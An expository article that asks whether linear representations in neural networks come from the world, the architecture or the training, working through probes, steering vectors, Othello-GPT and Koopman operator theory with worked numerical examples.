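# Do linear representations in neural networks come from the world or from the architecture?

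## What it means for a network to represent something linearly

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent features, meaning properties of their input, as directions in the space of their internal activity. A feature can be the language of a sentence, the state of a square on a game board, or the month a text mentions. Many methods for studying how trained networks compute rely on this hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

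It is unclear why linear representations appear in neural networks. They may come from the world. Some systems that look nonlinear follow linear laws when described by the right quantities, as Koopman operator theory makes precise, and a network that predicts such a system might learn those quantities. Linear representations may also come from the network itself, which consists largely of multiplications and additions, or from its training. Comparing these explanations requires some care because researchers use the word "linear" to mean several different things.

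### Activations, probes and steering

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. A list of *d* numbers is a vector, a point in a space with *d* dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers share one running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in.

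Consider a toy network with only two activations. French text adds (2, 1) to the vector and past tense adds (1, 1):

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| English, present tense | (0, 0) |
| French, present tense | (2, 1) |
| English, past tense | (1, 1) |
| French, past tense | (3, 2) |

A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to activations to predict a feature. A probe for French could subtract the second number from the first, which gives 1 in both French rows and 0 in both English rows. Steering means changing the activations, often by adding a vector, to change the output. For example, adding (2, 1) to the English past-tense vector (1, 1) gives (3, 2), the French past-tense vector. The network also contains linear readouts, which are parts that take a weighted sum of activations, as a probe does. Its final layer, for instance, computes such a sum to score each possible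 next word.

The French probe has weights (1, −1), while the steering vector for French is (2, 1). Steering with the probe's weights instead would also change the output of the past-tense probe, which has weights (−1, 2). If a researcher adds (1, −1) to the English past-tense vector, the result is (2, 0). The French probe's output rises from 0 to 2, but the past-tense probe's output drops from 1 to −2.

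Linear probes cannot detect some properties that the activations fully determine. One example is "French or past tense, but not both", which a small nonlinear probe could detect. It is true at (2, 1) and (1, 1), and false at (0, 0) and (3, 2). The two true points add up to (3, 2), and so do the two false ones. Any weighted sum of the coordinates therefore has the same total over both pairs, so it cannot be above a threshold at both true points and below it at both false points.

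### The hypothesis and its variants

The usual formulation comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A representation is linear if each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ, and an input in which the features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on produces the activation vector

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

The toy network is this formula with two features. Features are almost always nonlinear functions of the input (no simple sum over letters separates French from English, for example), but the activations are a linear function of the features. There can also be more features than dimensions, provided that few are active at once, which is the "superposition" of the title. Whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had no definition of "feature" they were confident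 in. They used a working definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but called it slightly circular.

The formulation also leaves open how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some of them that way. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since a long list of linear features is little evidence about the features nobody has found. There are also known exceptions to the strong form. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models place days and months on circles. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form can't be refuted, because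 a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the features it covers.

Olah later conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 wording had conflated two claims. The first is that each feature occupies a single dimension. The second, which Olah thinks matters far more, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and a more intense feature is a longer vector. Months arranged in a circle can still belong to a representation that is linear in this second sense, so a counterexample to the first claim need not count against the second.

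A further ambiguity concerns what researchers do with the directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three senses in use:

- **Shared subspace.** The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is parallel to the difference between "queen" and "king", and the same holds for other such pairs.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe predicts the value of the concept.
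- **Intervention.** Adding a steering vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

In a talk on the work, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) pointed out that these "a priori do not obviously have anything to do with each other". But they are connected at the final layer of a language model, where the probability of a next word *y* after a text *x* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). Here λ(*x*) is the vector for the text and γ(*y*) the vector for the word. Suppose all male–female word pairs differ along one direction γ̄. Then the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" is λ(*x*)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)), which is a positive multiple of λ(*x*)·γ̄, so the direction shared by the output words is also a linear probe on the text vector.

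Steering requires a different vector, λ̄. It must have a positive dot product with the probe direction of the target concept and a zero dot product with the probe direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. In the toy network, the French steering vector (2, 1) meets both conditions, since (2, 1)·(1, −1) = 1 for French and (2, 1)·(−1, 2) = 0 for tense. Park and colleagues show that a suitable inner product, a rule for measuring angles and lengths, converts probe directions into steering vectors. In the toy network, the matrix with rows (5, 3) and (3, 2) converts the French probe (1, −1) to the steering vector (2, 1) and the tense probe (−1, 2) to (1, 1).

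Ordinary angles are unsuitable because training does not fix them. Applying an invertible matrix *A* to the word vectors and compensating in the text vectors gives a model with identical predictions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that this makes the hypothesis a family of claims. When *A* transforms the activations, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av*, whereas a probe *w* becomes *A*⁻ᵀ*w* (the inverse transpose of *A* applied to *w*). Both are lists of *d* numbers, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

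### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose a definition meant to be falsifiable. It fixes a model *M*, a location *l* inside it (usually a layer), one feature *f* and a distribution *D* of inputs. The specification of the feature includes a function *y*(*x*) that gives the correct label for each input, a loss ℓ that scores mistakes and a tolerance ε. The model has *formed* a linear representation of the feature if some matrix *W* and constant *b* satisfy

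E[ ℓ( *W*·emb(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*) ) ] ≤ ε,

where emb(*x*) is the activation vector at *l* and the average E runs over inputs from *D*. When the loss simply counts errors, the left side is one minus the probe's accuracy. The model *uses* the representation if a specified intervention on emb(*x*) produces the corresponding change in its output. A probe can establish the first claim but not the second.

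The dataset belongs in the definition because results can depend on it. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word vectors, an early and widely used set, solved 75% of the analogies ("*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?") in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. The choice of feature can matter even more, as in the standard example, Othello-GPT.

In the board game Othello, players flip their opponent's discs to their own colour by enclosing them in a line between two of their own discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on sequences of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could still recover from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, which looked like evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

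Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same eight-layer network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and changed only the labels. Instead of labeling each disc black or white, they labeled it by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | Accuracy, lowest to highest across layers |
|---|---|
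| Linear; black, white, empty | 62.2–75.0% |
| Nonlinear; black, white, empty | 63.4–98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | 90.9–99.6% |
| Linear, on a network with random weights | 33.9–37.0% |

Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for colour adds little. If we allow 5% errors, the claim about "mine" and "yours" holds from the third of the eight readings onward, but the claim about colour holds at none of them.

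One labelling can succeed where the other fails because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If *m* is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and *p* is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then the disc's colour is the product *mp*, with +1 for black and −1 for white. This is the same pattern as "French or past tense, but not both", so a network could store *m* and *p* along perfect directions and still no linear probe could recover colour.

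Relabelling until a probe works could look like cheating, and Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this worry. They ask whether a neuron that held the squared distance between two planets, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity, would represent distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly. In Othello, there are two reasons to favour the relative labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the legality of a move depends only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The directions also work for steering. When Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, against 2.72 without the intervention. So the network forms and uses the representation, though perhaps not for everything, since late in the game it often settles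 on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the full board.

### Storing linearly and updating linearly

So far, linearity has described storage, meaning that a weighted sum of the activations at one moment yields the feature. Linearity can also describe change over time. A list of quantities *z* updates linearly if one fixed matrix *A* takes it from each time step to the next, *z*ₜ₊₁ = *Az*ₜ. A time step here is a step of a system or a text, not a layer of the network.

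The hour hand of a clock has linear updates in this sense, because its angle θ grows by 30 degrees an hour and a fixed rotation matrix takes the pair (cos θ, sin θ) to its next value. But a network could store θ as a single number from 0 to 360, and then no linear probe could recover cos θ from that number. Conversely, a network can represent a quantity that follows the rule *x*ₜ₊₁ = 4*x*ₜ(1 − *x*ₜ) along one direction, although the quantity's next value is not a fixed multiple of its present one.

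Koopman theory is primarily about how a system changes over time. Let *F* be the rule that takes the state *x* of a system to its next state. An observable *g* assigns a number to each state, and the Koopman operator *K* sends *g* to its value one step later, (*Kg*)(*x*) = *g*(*F*(*x*)). This operator is linear even when *F* is not. The definition doesn't involve neural networks, so an argument from Koopman theory to linear features needs two more premises: that a network that predicts the system learns the right observables, and that it stores them along directions.

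The second premise does not hold automatically, as Othello shows. As long as nobody captures a disc, each move multiplies its colour by 1 and, because the turn passes, its mine-or-yours value by −1. Both rules are linear, but the network stores only one of the two features linearly.

### Four possible causes

Researchers propose four kinds of causes for linear representations. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what should happen under each when an experimenter changes one factor and holds the rest fixed.

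| Possible cause | Source of the linearity | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| World and data | The process behind the data has a linear description, or its statistics favour some features | Different architectures trained on the same data arrive at the same linear features; changing the process changes them |
| Architecture | Linear readouts pick up most easily what lies along a direction | A flexible nonlinear readout weakens the linearity on the same data; with a linear readout, it survives a change of data |
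| Training objective | The loss rewards certain predictions in a certain form | The same network and data with a different target yield different linear features |
| Learning dynamics | Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours some solutions over others that fit equally well | Another training procedure that reaches the same loss can leave the features nonlinear |

Real explanations often combine rows of the table. For instance, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses both the objective and gradient descent to explain linear representations.

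Othello-GPT does not show whether linear representations come from the world, the architecture or the training objective. The poor result with random weights shows that the architecture does not represent the board linearly without training, but the architectural explanation is about trained networks, so this result does not rule it out. The world and the objective are harder to separate, because the rules of the game make "mine" and "yours" the useful distinction and the training target depends on those same rules. Training a network on the same games to report the colour of each disc would help. That network should still represent "mine" and "yours" linearly if the linear features follow from the game, and should represent colour linearly if they follow from the target.

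The world alone cannot explain why a network represents features linearly. If we distort the activations at one layer of a trained network with an invertible nonlinear map, then undo the distortion before the next layer, every output stays the same, and so does the loss on any data. But features that lay along directions in that layer may no longer do so. The data may well determine which quantities a network has to track, but since both versions of the network fit the data equally well, any tendency to store those quantities along straight lines has to come from the architecture or the training.

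## How the Koopman operator makes nonlinear dynamics linear

In 1931 the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed describing a mechanical system by how measurements of it change, rather than by how its state changes. According to Mezić (2020), in *Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning*, Koopman took the idea from quantum theory. By Mezić's count, Koopman's paper collected only 100 citations between 1931 and 1990, but more than 1,000 by 2020. Mezić had a large part in this revival of interest. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (Brunton, Budišić and colleagues, 2021) credits Mezić and coworkers with extending the theory from energy-conserving systems to systems that lose energy.

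### Linear for every system

The Koopman operator *K* acts on observables, which are functions of a system's state. It is defined by (*Kg*)(*x*) = *g*(*F*(*x*)), where *F* is the rule that takes each state to the next. The state of a pendulum, for example, is its angle and speed. If *g* is the height of the pendulum's weight, then *Kg* is the function that gives the height one step later.

For any observables *g* and *h* and any numbers *a* and *b*,

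(*K*(*ag* + *bh*))(*x*) = (*ag* + *bh*)(*F*(*x*))
= *a* *g*(*F*(*x*)) + *b* *h*(*F*(*x*)) = *a*(*Kg*)(*x*) + *b*(*Kh*)(*x*).

This proves that *K* is linear. The first line applies the definition of *K*, and the second applies the definition of adding functions. Neither uses any property of *F*, which could be smooth, chaotic or full of jumps. We therefore can't learn anything about a particular system from the fact that its *K* is linear.

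The Koopman operator acts on a system's observables, which form a space with infinitely many dimensions if the system has infinitely many states. Weighted sums of a network's activations can only cover a small part of that space. So it matters whether the system has a small closed set of observables, a finite set whose next values are linear combinations of its present values. Many systems have no useful set of this kind. If *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ do form a closed set, we can lift each state *x* to the list *z* = (*g*₁(*x*), …, *g*ₙ(*x*)), and a fixed *n* × *n* matrix *A* then updates the list exactly, *z*ₜ₊₁ = *Az*ₜ. The next value of any weighted sum of the *g*'s is also a weighted sum of the *g*'s, which is why mathematicians call their span a Koopman-invariant subspace.

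A useful closed set has to carry the quantities we want to predict, and some don't. The constant observable 1 forms a closed set for every system, and the energy of a frictionless pendulum forms one because it never changes, but neither tells us where the pendulum is. In *On the Existence of Koopman Linear Embeddings for Controlled Nonlinear Systems*, Shang, Haseli and colleagues (2026) require a linear readout of the state, meaning a second matrix *C* with *x* = *Cz*, so that weighted sums of the lifted list *z* give back the original state *x*.

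### A quadratic system

Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, analyse a system of the following kind. Its state is a pair of numbers, and each step changes them by the rule

*x*₁ → 0.9*x*₁
*x*₂ → 0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁².

To find a closed set, start with *x*₁ and *x*₂ and add whatever their updates require. The update of *x*₂ contains *x*₁², so *x*₁² has to join the set. Its own next value is (0.9*x*₁)² = 0.81*x*₁², a multiple of itself, so the search ends with three observables. These are the rows of the matrix *A*:

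| Next value of | Weight on *x*₁ | Weight on *x*₂ | Weight on *x*₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| *x*₁² | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Suppose the system starts at (1, 2), which lifts to (1, 2, 1). Multiplying repeatedly by *A* gives the first three columns of values below:

| Step | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁² | *x*₂ − *x*₁² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.31 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
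| 2 | 0.81 | 0.9061 | 0.6561 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.6564 | 0.5314 | 0.125 |

The first number is squared only once, in the initial lift. After that, the linear dynamics keep the third number equal to the square of the first.

The lifted system is exact at every state, whereas the usual way to linearise a system is to approximate it near a resting point. Close to (0, 0) the term 0.31*x*₁² is tiny, so the approximation drops it and halves *x*₂ at every step. Starting from (1, 2), it predicts *x*₂ = 1 after one step, but the true value is 1.31. After ten steps it predicts 0.002, but the true value is 0.123.

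### Eigenfunctions and modes

The last column of the table halves at each step. This happens from every starting point, because the next value of *x*₂ − *x*₁² is

(0.5*x*₂ + 0.31*x*₁²) − 0.81*x*₁² = 0.5(*x*₂ − *x*₁²).

A Koopman eigenfunction is an observable that each step multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Thus *x*₂ − *x*₁² is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. Setting the coefficient to 0.31, which is 0.81 − 0.5, only simplifies the formula. With a different coefficient *c*, the eigenfunction would be *x*₂ − (*c*/0.31)*x*₁².

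The observables *x*₁ and *x*₁² are eigenfunctions too, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.81. Eigenfunctions make long forecasts easy. Since *x*₂ is the sum of *x*₂ − *x*₁² and *x*₁², its value *t* steps after the start at (1, 2) is 0.5ᵗ + 0.81ᵗ. The whole state is a sum of the same kind:

(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁·(1, 0) + *x*₁²·(0, 1) + (*x*₂ − *x*₁²)·(0, 1).

The fixed vectors in this sum are the Koopman modes. Each mode is the pattern in the state that grows, shrinks or oscillates with its eigenfunction. Mezić introduced this decomposition in 2005.

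Probes and steering vectors also differ in the lifted space. The weights (0, 1, −1) act as a linear probe that reads *x*₂ − *x*₁² from the list (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁²). Adding the steering vector (0, 1, 0) raises that quantity by 1 without changing *x*₁ or *x*₁². Adding the probe's weights to the list (1, 2, 1) would instead give (1, 3, 0), which is not the lift of any state, because *x*₁² must be 1 when *x*₁ is 1.

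The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction. If φ has eigenvalue λ and ψ has eigenvalue μ, then one step takes φψ to λφ·μψ, so φψ has eigenvalue λμ. In the quadratic system, this gives *x*₁³ with eigenvalue 0.729 and *x*₁(*x*₂ − *x*₁²) with eigenvalue 0.45. Taking further products gives infinitely many observables that update linearly, even in a system with a small closed set. If a network learns some of them, the operator alone can't explain why it learns those and not others.

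The size of the closed set we need also depends on the readout. The pair *x*₁ and *x*₂ − *x*₁² is closed by itself, so two numbers are enough for linear updates. But to recover *x*₂ from that pair, we have to square *x*₁. If the readout must be linear, we need the third number.

*Learning Linear Representations of Nonlinear Dynamics Using Deep Learning* (Ahmed, del Rio-Chanona and Mercangöz, 2022) gives an example in which a single observable is enough to make the dynamics linear, if the readout can be nonlinear. In the continuous-time system d*x*/d*t* = *x*², the observable *z* = exp(−1/*x*) obeys the linear law d*z*/d*t* = *z*. If *x* starts at 1, it becomes infinite at time 1, while *z* only grows from 0.37 to 1. The divergence comes from the formula that recovers *x* from *z*, *x* = −1/ln *z*, because ln *z* goes to zero as *z* approaches 1.

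### A cycle needs two dimensions

Consider a pointer that, like the hour hand of a clock, turns 30 degrees per step and is back at its start after twelve. The fixed matrix that updates the cosine and sine of its angle θ comes from the addition formulas of trigonometry:

cos(θ + 30°) = 0.866 cos θ − 0.5 sin θ
sin(θ + 30°) = 0.5 cos θ + 0.866 sin θ.

Cosine and sine therefore form a closed pair. If the pair starts at (1, 0), the matrix takes it to (0.866, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.866), then (0, 1), and the pair returns to (1, 0) after twelve steps.

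A single real number that updates linearly can't track the pointer through all twelve positions. Numbering the positions from 0 to 11 fails because each step adds 1 except the last, which takes 11 back to 0. The cosine of the pointer's angle also fails, because it is 0.5 at both position 2 and position 10, but its next value is 0 in the first case and 0.866 in the second. No other real-valued observable works either. If each step multiplied it by λ, twelve steps would multiply it by λ¹² and return the pointer to its start, so λ¹² would have to equal 1. The only real solutions are 1 and −1, so the observable either stays constant or changes sign at every step. At best, it separates even positions from odd ones. Allowing a constant offset in the update doesn't help.

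With complex numbers, the pair becomes a single eigenfunction, cos θ + *i* sin θ, and each step multiplies it by cos 30° + *i* sin 30°. Mezić represents rotations with eigenfunctions of this kind. A network with real activations still needs two dimensions to store the eigenfunction's value, because a complex number consists of two real ones.

A cycle such as the months can thus have exactly linear dynamics even though its positions lie on a curve. The dynamics do not determine which circle the positions lie on. The pair cos 5θ and sin 5θ is also closed and also takes a different value at each of the twelve positions, but it puts them in a different order around the circle.

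### Systems with random steps

When the next state is partly random, the Koopman operator gives the expected next value of an observable:

(*Kg*)(*x*) = E[ *g*(next state) | present state = *x* ].

The operator remains linear because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. If it has *N* states, an observable *g* is a list of *N* numbers. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*. Then (*Kg*)(*i*) is the sum of *P*ᵢⱼ*g*(*j*) over all *j*, which is entry *i* of the product *Pg*. The Koopman operator of a finite Markov chain is therefore its transition matrix.

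Suppose the weather follows these probabilities:

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Let *g* be 0 on sunny days and 1 on rainy days. Applying the matrix once gives (0.1, 0.6), the chances of rain tomorrow if today is sunny or rainy, respectively. Applying it again gives (0.15, 0.4), the chances of rain the day after tomorrow. The function that is 1 on sunny days and −4 on rainy days is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5. Its expected value tomorrow is 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−4) = 0.5 if today is sunny and 0.4·1 + 0.6·(−4) = −2 if today is rainy. Only the expectation halves, since tomorrow's actual value is again either 1 or −4. For the same reason, products of eigenfunctions need not be eigenfunctions in a random system. The square of this one is 1 on sunny days and 16 on rainy days, and its expected next values are 2.5 and 10, which are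 2.5 times 1 and 0.625 times 16.

*Koopman Operators for Modeling Dynamical Systems and Time Series* (Shalizi, 2022) compares this operator with one that acts on probability distributions. If *p* lists today's probabilities of sun and rain, then *P*ᵀ*p* (the transpose of *P*, multiplied by *p*) lists tomorrow's. Both operators are linear, and they give the same forecasts.

Every finite system has a closed set, because we can use one observable per state that is 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The pointer with twelve positions is a Markov chain whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. This method gives it a closed set of twelve observables, although cosine and sine already form a closed set of two. Othello with randomly chosen legal moves is also a finite Markov chain if the state includes whose turn it is. But its 64 squares, each with three possible contents, allow up to 3⁶⁴ (about 3.4 ×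 10³⁰) arrangements, and a linear description with that many observables would not help a network.

### Estimating the operator from data

*A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2014) points out that the operator belongs to the dynamical system, not to a set of data. But researchers often don't know *F* and have only measurements. The standard tool is then dynamic mode decomposition, which Schmid introduced to study fluid flows. It takes pairs of successive states, *x*ₘ and *y*ₘ = *F*(*x*ₘ), and finds the matrix *A* that minimizes the sum of the squared errors ‖*y*ₘ − *Ax*ₘ‖². Rowley and colleagues then connected the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this matrix to Koopman eigenvalues and modes. Shalizi irreverently describes the method as "fit a VAR(1) to successive observations and then prophesy upon the eigenvectors", where a VAR(1) is a linear regression of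 each observation on the one before.

The method's weakness is that its only observables are the measurements themselves. When we fit it to the three steps of the quadratic system in the table above, the best prediction for the next *x*₂ is about 0.181*x*₁ + 0.565*x*₂, which matches all three steps to within 0.004. But from the state (−1, 2) it predicts 0.95, while the true next value is 1.31. The linear terms approximate the effect of *x*₁² only near the states in the data, and different data would give a different formula. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ varied independently and symmetrically around zero, a large sample would give roughly 0.5*x*₂, with no weight on *x*₁.

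Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, extended the method to nonlinear observables. The user chooses a dictionary, a list of observables Ψ(*x*) = (ψ₁(*x*), …, ψₙ(*x*)), and the procedure minimises the sum of ‖Ψ(*y*ₘ) − *A*Ψ(*x*ₘ)‖². If Ψ(*x*) is a column of numbers, the solution is

*A* = [ Σ Ψ(*y*ₘ)Ψ(*x*ₘ)ᵀ ] [ Σ Ψ(*x*ₘ)Ψ(*x*ₘ)ᵀ ]⁺,

where the sums run over the data and ⁺ means the inverse or, if there is none, its closest substitute (the pseudoinverse). With the dictionary (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₁²), the same three steps that misled the simpler method determine the true matrix exactly. The formula also works for random systems. With one observable per state of a Markov chain, it returns the observed transition frequencies, such as the share of sunny days that rain followed.

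The procedure finds the best matrix for a given dictionary, but the user has to choose the dictionary, and Williams and colleagues left open how best to do so. A poor choice can give wrong predictions. For example, if the method is fitted only to a pointer's cosine over a full cycle, it gives the single number 0.866, and so predicts that the cosine will shrink to 0.18 after twelve steps, when it actually returns to 1. Tu and colleagues (2013) analyse this failure for a standing wave in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* and fix it by pairing each measurement with the next one. This works for the pointer because each new cosine equals 1.732 times the latest one minus the one before, so a matrix can compute each pair exactly from the previous pair.

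Adding observables can also break a closed set. If we add *x*₁*x*₂ to the dictionary for the quadratic system, the next value of *x*₁*x*₂ is 0.45*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.279*x*₁³, so the set is no longer closed unless we also add *x*₁³. Shang and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, the error of forecasts over a fixed number of steps tends to zero as the dictionary and the data grow, but it need not fall steadily.

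A neural network can learn the dictionary instead. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton (2017), in *Deep learning for universal linear embeddings of nonlinear dynamics*, trained an encoder to turn states into a few observables and a decoder to turn them back. The training loss penalised errors in reconstructing the state, errors in predicting future states, and nonlinearity in how the observables were updated. On a continuous-time system similar to the quadratic one, the network found coordinates that flatten the curve *x*₂ = *x*₁². Ahmed and colleagues trained a similar network and explained that the decoder is necessary because a network trained only to make the updates linear could minimise its loss by setting every observable to zero.

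These networks show that gradient descent can find Koopman observables when the loss includes a term that rewards linear updates. Language models and Othello-GPT are trained without such a term, so any linear updates inside them must have another cause.

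## Which systems have a small linear description

For the world to be that other cause, it must supply a small closed set of observables that carries the state. Carrying the state can mean only that the lift is one-to-one, so that different states get different lists of observables and some function, possibly a nonlinear one, recovers the state. It can also mean, more strictly, that the readout is linear, *x* = *Cz*.

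A system has a finite closed set of observables with a linear readout exactly when the functions *x*, *F*(*x*), *F*(*F*(*x*)) and so on span a space with finitely many dimensions. If *x* = *Cz* and *z*ₜ₊₁ = *Az*ₜ, then the state *t* steps from now is *CA*ᵗ*z*, so these functions are all weighted sums of the finitely many observables in *z*. Conversely, if the functions span a finite-dimensional space, a basis of that space is a closed set with a linear readout. The quadratic system meets this condition because its later states only involve *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁². The rule *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*) does not, because the state after *t* steps is a polynomial of degree 2ᵗ in the starting value, and polynomials of ever higher degree can't all be weighted sums of the same finite set of observables.

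### One stable equilibrium

An equilibrium is a state that never changes, and its basin of attraction is the set of states from which the system ends up there. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) proved in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity* that, under mild conditions, a continuous-time system with a stable equilibrium has an exact linear description on the whole basin. This description needs only as many observables as the state has dimensions, and the lift is continuous and one-to-one.

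Their construction surrounds the equilibrium with a closed surface that every other trajectory in the basin crosses exactly once. It labels each state on those trajectories with the point where its trajectory crosses the surface and the time τ until the crossing, which is negative if the crossing is in the past. Stretching the surface into a unit sphere turns the crossing point into a vector *p* of length 1, and the lifted state is *e*^τ *p*. Over time, *p* stays fixed and τ falls at a constant rate, so the lifted state shrinks exponentially towards zero without changing direction.

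Kvalheim and Sontag also show that the lift of a smooth system can be smooth away from the equilibrium if the number of dimensions is not five. In five dimensions, the claim is equivalent to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in topology.

The theorem supports the explanation from the world less than it seems to. For example, the system d*x*/d*t* = −*x*³ settles at 0, and for positive *x* the observable *z* = exp(−1/(2*x*²)) obeys the linear law d*z*/d*t* = −*z*. But *z* is about 2 × 10⁻²² at *x* = 0.1, and by *x* = 0.05 it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. So although the lift is exact and one-to-one, no network could use it near the equilibrium.

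The system also does not determine the linear law. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that any matrix whose trajectories all decay to zero can serve as the law. For instance, under the rule *x* → *x*/2, *x* has eigenvalue 0.5 and its cube root has eigenvalue 0.79. Some further factor would have to determine which one a network represents.

### Cycles

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, give an example of a system that settles into a cycle. Its state is a point in the plane with distance *r* from the origin and angle θ, and it obeys

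d*r*/d*t* = *r* − *r*³, dθ/d*t* = 1.

A point that starts anywhere except the origin approaches the circle *r* = 1 and keeps going round it. The observables cos θ, sin θ and *w* = 1/*r*² − 1 form a closed set, since the first two rotate and *w* shrinks as *e*^(−2*t*). The lift is one-to-one, but the readout is nonlinear because *r* = 1/√(1 + *w*). A linear readout would need infinitely many observables, because expanding 1/√(1 + *we*^(−2*t*)) gives terms in *e*^(−2*t*), *e*^(−4*t*), *e*^(−6*t*) and so on, and a finite linear system has only finitely many decay rates.

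Not every stable cycle has even a one-to-one lift. Kvalheim and Arathoon (2023), in *Linearizability of flows by embeddings*, proved that a continuous one exists exactly when each trajectory near the cycle falls into step with some point on it, and that point depends continuously on where the trajectory starts. Their counterexample is

d*r*/d*t* = −(*r* − 1)³, dθ/d*t* = *r*.

Here *r* − 1 shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(2*t*). A point that starts outside the circle therefore moves ahead of a point that started on it by an angle of about √(2*t*), which grows without bound.

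### Lasting categories

Let *B* be a basin of attraction and let 1_*B* be its indicator function, the observable that is 1 for states in *B* and 0 for all others. A state lies in *B* exactly when its next state does, so

(*K*1_*B*)(*x*) = 1_*B*(*F*(*x*)) = 1_*B*(*x*).

The indicator is therefore an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. So is every property that never changes, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum or the language of a text written in a single language. A category that tends to last comes close. For example, if an observable is +1 or −1 and flips with probability 1% at each step, its expected next value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 times its present value.

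This gives the explanation from the world too many candidates. If a text's language and tense both stay the same throughout, then so does "French or past tense, but not both", which is also an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Linear updates can't explain why, in the toy network, language and tense each had a direction but no linear probe could find this combination.

### Several equilibria

If two points are equilibria of a linear system, so is every point on the line through them. When a system with two isolated equilibria is lifted to a linear one, the lifted states can therefore meet the line through the two lifted equilibria only at those two points. According to Liu and colleagues, the 2015 paper by Brunton and colleagues that introduced the quadratic example claimed that such a lift is impossible.

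A system with two isolated equilibria can have a small linear description. Kvalheim and Arathoon give the example of a rotating sphere, where only the two poles stay fixed. The three coordinates of a point on the sphere follow a linear equation. In the full three-dimensional space, the equilibria of that equation form a line, the axis of rotation, which meets the sphere only at the poles.

Liu and colleagues found conditions under which the impossibility does hold. Their theorem concerns limit sets. The limit set of a trajectory consists of the states that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to, however late we look, and it may be an equilibrium or a cycle. Suppose that

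- a continuous path within the region of interest joins any two of its states, and no trajectory leaves the region;
- each trajectory stays within a compact part of the region, which for the whole plane just means that it stays bounded;
- the region has at most countably many limit sets.

Then every continuous lift to a finite linear system maps all the limit sets to the same set. If there are two or more limit sets, the lift can't be one-to-one.

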